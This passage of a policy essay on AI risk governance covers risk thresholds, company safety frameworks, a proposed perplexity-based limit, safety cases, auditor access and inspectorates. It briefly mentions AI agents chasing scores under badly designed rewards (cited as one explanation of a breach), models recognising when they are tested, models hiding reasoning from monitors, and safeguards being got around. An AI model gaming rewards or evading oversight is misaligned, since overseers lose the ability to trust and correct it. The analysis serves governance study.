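Both groups are right to leave out a probability of extinction, because the available estimates are so poor. But the Safety Report's scenarios describe how capable AI might become, not how many people might die, so a health minister can't use them to decide how many hospital beds to prepare. For a few scenarios, such as a pandemic that starts with an AI model's help, either group could publish the tree of steps leading to the catastrophe, giving a range for each step that has evidence and leaving the others blank.

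## Judging whether a risk is acceptable, and who is able to judge

Two governments can accept the same estimate of a risk and still decide differently. Suppose both believe that a new model adds a 1 in 2,500 chance per year of an attack that kills at least 100 people. One approves the model because it expects better medicines from it, while the other refuses because the people who might die never agreed to take that chance. Their disagreement isn't about any fact, so more research won't settle it.

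### Can a scientific panel call a risk too high?

The General Assembly told the Panel to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". On a strict reading, the Panel may report the figure of 1 in 2,500 but may not call it too high. It could still point out that the figure is twice the limit British regulators apply to accidents at industrial sites, or that it exceeds a limit the government itself has adopted, because these are factual comparisons that leave the conclusion to ministers.

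For decades, climate scientists have assessed the risks and left governments to decide which are acceptable. In the 1992 climate convention, governments promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate without defining the word. The IPCC described the damage at different levels of warming but didn't define "dangerous" either. In 2015, governments agreed to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Agreeing on this target took 23 years, which is too slow for AI, but governments couldn't say that scientists had imposed it on them.

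The case for this separation is strong. Knowing how viruses spread doesn't qualify anyone to decide how much danger other people should live with, and nobody elected the Panel's 40 members. Governments would also trust the estimates less if they suspected the Panel had adjusted them to get a policy adopted.

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that assessing evidence can never be completely separated from making value judgments. Scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept a claim, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more evidence that a drug isn't poisonous than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

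Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial with 153 novices used the customary standard, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. But a trial of that size had a 64% chance of missing a doubling of the odds of success. Anyone who reads "no significant difference" as "safe" is making a value judgment, knowingly or not, to guard much more carefully against false alarms than against missed dangers.

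Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let others decide. This works well for the trial's confidence interval, but it doesn't help with choices that come before any result, such as which harms to study.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI already makes some judgments of this kind. In its July report, it writes that a "balanced approach" to governance would combine binding laws with voluntary codes, which is mild advice. It also calls developers' safeguards against misuse insufficient. That judgment depends on how much misuse is acceptable, and the Panel doesn't specify a level. If it did, a government with different priorities could substitute its own level.

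### Limits on harm

A risk threshold is a level of risk or capability, set in advance, at which a stated action must follow. Older industries define many of their thresholds as a yearly or hourly probability of harm.

| Regulator | What the limit applies to | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| UK Health and Safety Executive | A worker's risk of dying in an accident at work | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| UK Health and Safety Executive | A member of the public's risk of dying because of an industrial site | 1 in 10,000 a year |
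| UK Health and Safety Executive | An accident at one site that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Severe damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 reactor-years |
| American and European aviation regulators | Any one type of system failure that would destroy an airliner | 1 in a billion flight hours |

The British figures are the highest risks the regulator will tolerate. An operator whose risk is below them must still reduce it until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The regulator usually treats a person's risk as broadly acceptable only when it is about 1 in a million a year or lower.

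Aviation regulators derived their figure from accident statistics. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those came from failures of the aircraft's systems. The regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident in 10 million hours. They then assumed that about 100 different failures could destroy an airliner and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave a limit of one in a billion hours for each.

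Nobody can repeat this calculation for AI, because there is no accident record and no agreed list of failures. Nobody has divided a risk allowance among developers either. If ten companies each kept the added risk of a mass-casualty attack just below 1 in 5,000 a year, their combined added risk would be almost 1 in 500 a year.

The estimates are also too imprecise to use for enforcing a limit. In the invented event tree, the model added a 1 in 2,500 chance a year of a release that kills at least 100 people, which is twice the British limit for accidents with 50 deaths. But given the range of results from the laboratory trial, the true effect could be between a small reduction in the risk and an increase of about 1 in 600. A company could dispute any ruling that relied on such an estimate.

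Developers tend to avoid putting a number on acceptable risk. According to thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that risks can never be exactly zero but that the right choices can make them "very small". A British regulator would ask him to specify how small those risks would be.

### Limits on what a model can do

Because they can't measure the harm, AI companies set most of their thresholds on capability. In principle, an assessor can derive a capability threshold from a tolerated level of harm. In the event tree, let *f* be the factor by which the model multiplies the group's chance of making a working virus. The added yearly risk of a release is then

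0.2 × 0.5 × 0.02 × (*f* − 1) × 0.5 = 0.001 × (*f* − 1).

If a government tolerates an added risk of 1 in 5,000, or 0.0002, then *f* can be at most 1.2, so any model that raises the group's chance of success by more than a fifth would cross the threshold. This limit holds only if the other numbers stay the same.

| Circumstances | Highest tolerable value of *f* |
|---|---|
| As in the event tree | 1.2 |
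| Twice as likely that a group tries | 1.1 |
| The model's safeguards stop nine attempts in ten instead of five | 2.0 |

A capability threshold leaves out everything that happens outside the model, including how many people would die. A threshold fixed at 1.2 would be too strict if the developer had improved its safeguards, and too lax if more groups became interested in causing pandemics, a change that no test of the model would reveal.

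Even the capability is hard to measure this precisely. Researchers would need about 8,100 novices in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 7.9%, a factor of 1.2. Companies therefore describe their thresholds in words. For instance, OpenAI's "High" level for biology applies to a model that gives novices "meaningful" help in creating a known threat, which leaves open whether a factor of 1.4 would count.

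The decisive advantage of capability thresholds is that a developer can check them before anyone gets hurt. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), an international research agenda, describes thresholds as early warnings or red lines. It also lists practical thresholds for unacceptable risk among the problems researchers still have to solve.

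### What companies promised, and what their frameworks contain now

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, with thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below its thresholds. The commitments are voluntary, and each company chooses its own thresholds.

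OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels" in a similar way. Neither company states a probability of harm that it would tolerate. OpenAI also says it may relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

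Anthropic has moved furthest from fixed thresholds. Under version 3 of its policy, it publishes a risk report every three to six months, maintains a plan for future safety work, and lets senior leaders and the board veto big advances. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi calls this a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. A critic whose list appears in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* objects that Anthropic has abandoned its promise to unilaterally slow down or stop if it can't give enough assurance about the risks.

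Such changes make a company's decision depend on its rivals' behaviour as well as on the danger of its model, and the signatories in Seoul made no exception for rivals' behaviour. The usual defence, which may be true, is that a careful company that stops alone leaves the lead to careless ones.

Casper and Mindermann note that some companies have revised their frameworks when models crossed earlier thresholds. A company may have a good reason to do this, such as finding that a test measured the wrong thing. But if the same people choose the threshold, run the test and decide whether to revise the threshold, outsiders can't tell whether the revision was justified.

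The EU's Code of Practice somewhat limits companies' freedom to decide what risk is acceptable. For each systemic risk, a signatory must define measurable risk tiers, based mainly on capabilities, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. It must explain why it considers the risk acceptable, leave a safety margin, and hold back or withdraw the model if the risk is not acceptable. The company still proposes the acceptable level, but it must give its reasons in a report to the Commission's AI Office, which can challenge them.

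### The proposal to limit models by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure even further removed from harm. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked developers to agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

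OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November. They want developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. If a model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the loss is (0.69 + 2.08) ÷ 2, or 1.39, and the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been chosen from four equally likely options.

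A developer can measure a model's perplexity, which reflects how well it predicts text, before the model has learned to use tools or follow instructions, so a limit based on perplexity could take effect early. Several laws use the amount of computation instead. A METR researcher, speaking personally in thezvi's post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, argues that perplexity may be a better measure because developers are getting more out of the same computation.

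Anthropic's figures support that argument. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. California's law uses that threshold to define a frontier model, so those models fall outside the definition if Anthropic counts operations as the law does.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to the proposal on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, mainly because loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems, write code and act as agents. IT之家 gives the figures he used. The capability index in the table is Anthropic's version of an index from the research group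 Epoch AI, and a higher score means a more capable model.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game the measure. A limit on pretraining alone might lead them to use more reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards can then teach agents to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals, which is one explanation of the breach at OpenAI.

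Kaplan adds that Anthropic's larger pretrained models have recently scored better on automated tests for misalignment, with 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). He warns that these scores are hard to interpret because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Still, the scores suggest that a limit on pretraining could hold back the better-behaved models.

Companies' scores would also be hard to compare because, as thezvi points out, they depend on the test text and on how a model divides text into tokens. The same post quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. This is the most serious problem with using perplexity as a threshold for catastrophic risk. No one can say how many deaths to expect at a loss of 0.85, so a government can't set a limit based on how much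 harm it tolerates.

Pachocki didn't propose perplexity as the only measurement, so Kaplan's objections don't defeat the whole proposal. Perplexity could be a useful trigger for closer examination, but a hard limit based on it would probably stop some of the wrong models. Kaplan prefers a combination of capability benchmarks, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, data on how much AI speeds up AI research, and outside auditors who work inside the company. He would also have developers wait before using a new model to build its successor.

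The milestone for monitoring may be as hard to define as the limit. Kaplan concedes that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when asked. A developer could therefore approach the next limit while the safeguard required for it weakens.

The proposal is also incomplete. According to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in calling for common industry standard on powerful AI models*, Pachocki did not specify the first limit or a date. Altman linked the proposal to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed in September. Trump called that accord "morally binding", so no court could enforce it.

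### Safety cases

A threshold defines when a developer should act. To show that it has done enough, the developer can write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Oil companies have had to write safety cases for British offshore platforms since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people in 1988.

A safety case consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. A very short one for an AI model might read:

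- *Claim.* Novices who use this model are less than twice as likely to produce a virus as novices who have only the internet.
- *Argument.* The tasks in a laboratory trial resemble the real work, and if the model doubled novices' success, the trial would have shown it.
- *Evidence.* In the trial, 5.2% of novices with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

The argument fails, even though the evidence looks reassuring, because the trial's confidence interval goes up to 2.62. The developer could run a bigger trial, or claim only that the model doesn't triple participants' success. The format is valuable because it lets a critic find the weak step, which would be much harder if the developer published only the two percentages.

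Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, has criticised safety cases because an author whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. The British military aircraft Nimrod is the standard example. Its safety case was complete on paper when one of the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the safety case's authors had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that caused the fire.

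One remedy is to pay a separate team to argue that the system is dangerous. Altman seems to have something like this in mind, since he wants developers to agree on how to "red-team" safety cases, or attack them to find flaws. The Code of Practice takes a smaller step in this direction by requiring signatories to state the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold.

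Outside reviewers can help even if they agree with the company. According to thezvi, METR questioned the method of one of Anthropic's risk reports but agreed with its conclusion that the risk was low. A government learns more from this than from simple approval, because it knows which part of the reasoning to check when Anthropic applies the same method to a stronger model.

### How much an assessor has to see

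A critic can challenge only what the company lets her see. *Black-box access is insufficient for rigorous AI audits* (Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access to an AI system.

| Access | What the assessor gets | What she can check |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | She can send the model requests and read its answers | Whether she can make it produce something harmful |
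| Grey-box | Some internal data as well, such as the probability of each next token | How close it came to giving a different answer |
| White-box | The weights and everything the model computes, with permission to retrain it | Whether safety training merely hides an ability, and whether the model recognised a test |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, internal test results and company records | Whether test answers leaked into training, and whether the company left out bad results |

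Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that an assessor with black-box access can find failures but can't rule them out. In a competition that Casper and Mindermann describe, participants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use, but nobody knows how many they missed.

White-box access helps an assessor find some capabilities that prompting alone misses. If a model explains how to grow a virus after brief retraining, it probably had the knowledge already, but an assessor who could only send it requests might have seen only refusals. This matters most for open-weight models, because any user can retrain them in the same way.

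Companies object that wider access could leak their weights and trade secrets, which is a reasonable concern given how much other companies and governments want them. Casper, Ezell and colleagues suggest that assessors could work through a controlled interface or on the company's premises, under legal duties of confidentiality. On the premises, an assessor can examine the weights without taking a copy away.

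The use of outside evaluators varies a great deal. After the Hugging Face breach, outside investigators read the agents' records, but only the records for seven days of an incident that lasted months. *AI #197*, by thezvi, mentions that OpenAI has since said it will allow some form of evaluators who work inside the company. Signatories of the Code of Practice must generally use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe or they have searched for evaluators and found none.

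Assessors who have access may still not be independent, because an evaluator who needs an invitation to the next test has a reason to be lenient in this one. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also finds that the companies being evaluated largely design the safety evaluation methods themselves, and contrasts this with the independent assessment of medicines and aircraft.

Drug companies also design and pay for most trials of their own products. But in the United States they usually discuss the plan for a major trial with the regulator beforehand, and they have to give it the data on individual patients so its statisticians can redo the analysis. AI companies could keep designing their own tests if someone else had a similar right to see the plans and the raw results.

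### Who knows enough to judge

Few governments could use such a right today. The Panel reports that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI found in 2024 that 118 countries were party to none of seven prominent international AI governance initiatives, while seven rich countries were party to all of them.

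A lack of local testers also leaves dangers undiscovered. For example, the Panel says a tester in London or San Francisco would be unlikely to think of a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language. The Panel suggests regional safety institutes and placements for regulators' technical staff. This is more realistic than a full testing laboratory in every country, because few people can do this work and AI companies pay them far more than governments do.

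### A panel, a network of institutes and an inspectorate

A government may be unable to check whether a company is keeping a safety promise. Anthropic said in November 2026 that for 14 days after training a new frontier model, it would not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, objects that nobody outside the company can audit this. Safety research is exempt from the rule, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research.

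A panel that reviews literature, like the UN's, could say whether waiting periods tend to reveal problems, but only once someone has published a study on it. Government institutes could test the model during the 14 days if Anthropic gave it to them. Neither the panel nor the institutes could find out what Anthropic's researchers did with the model during that time, but an inspector with legal powers could read the logs.

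| | Panel that reviews literature | Network of testing institutes | Inspectorate with legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can see | Published research and what companies volunteer | Models that companies choose to share | Models, records and staff, including models that the company never releases |
| What it could establish | Whether the methods are sound, and where experts disagree | What a model can do, and whether another institute gets the same result | Whether the company's account is true and complete |
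| What it can do about an unacceptable risk | Describe it | Warn the company and the government | Order the company to reduce it or stop |
| Where it works | Everywhere | Wherever companies cooperate | Only where a law or treaty applies |

A panel is the cheapest of the three, and one set up by the UN has the widest legitimacy, but any panel depends on what others choose to publish.

In November 2024, nine countries and the EU launched an international network of their AI safety institutes. Its members have run joint tests, including tests of AI agents in several languages. If institutes in Singapore and London get the same result, a company can't easily dismiss it as one government's opinion. But an institute that depends on a company's cooperation may hesitate to publish a damaging result, because the company could refuse to share its next model.

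The EU comes closest to having an inspectorate. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through independent experts, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. It lacks some powers that nuclear regulators have. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, stations inspectors permanently at every operating nuclear power plant.

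Legal powers are of little use without expertise. The American aviation regulator had the powers it needed over Boeing, but it had delegated much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees and didn't fully understand the aircraft's new flight-control software. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. An AI inspectorate would also be tempted to delegate assessments to developers, since the people who understand a frontier model best work for its developer.

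An inspectorate would therefore need the institutes' testers, and probably a scientific panel's advice on which tests to trust. It would also need someone to set the maximum acceptable level of risk. If an elected government doesn't set it, the inspectors will end up either setting it themselves or checking each company against the level that company has chosen.

Guterres asked in Bridgetown for "independent and credible oversight" but did not say which of these arrangements he meant. A worldwide inspectorate would need the consent of the United States and China. The EU can make inspection a condition of access to its market, but a small country can't and would have to rely on another government's inspectors, though it could at least ask to read their reports.
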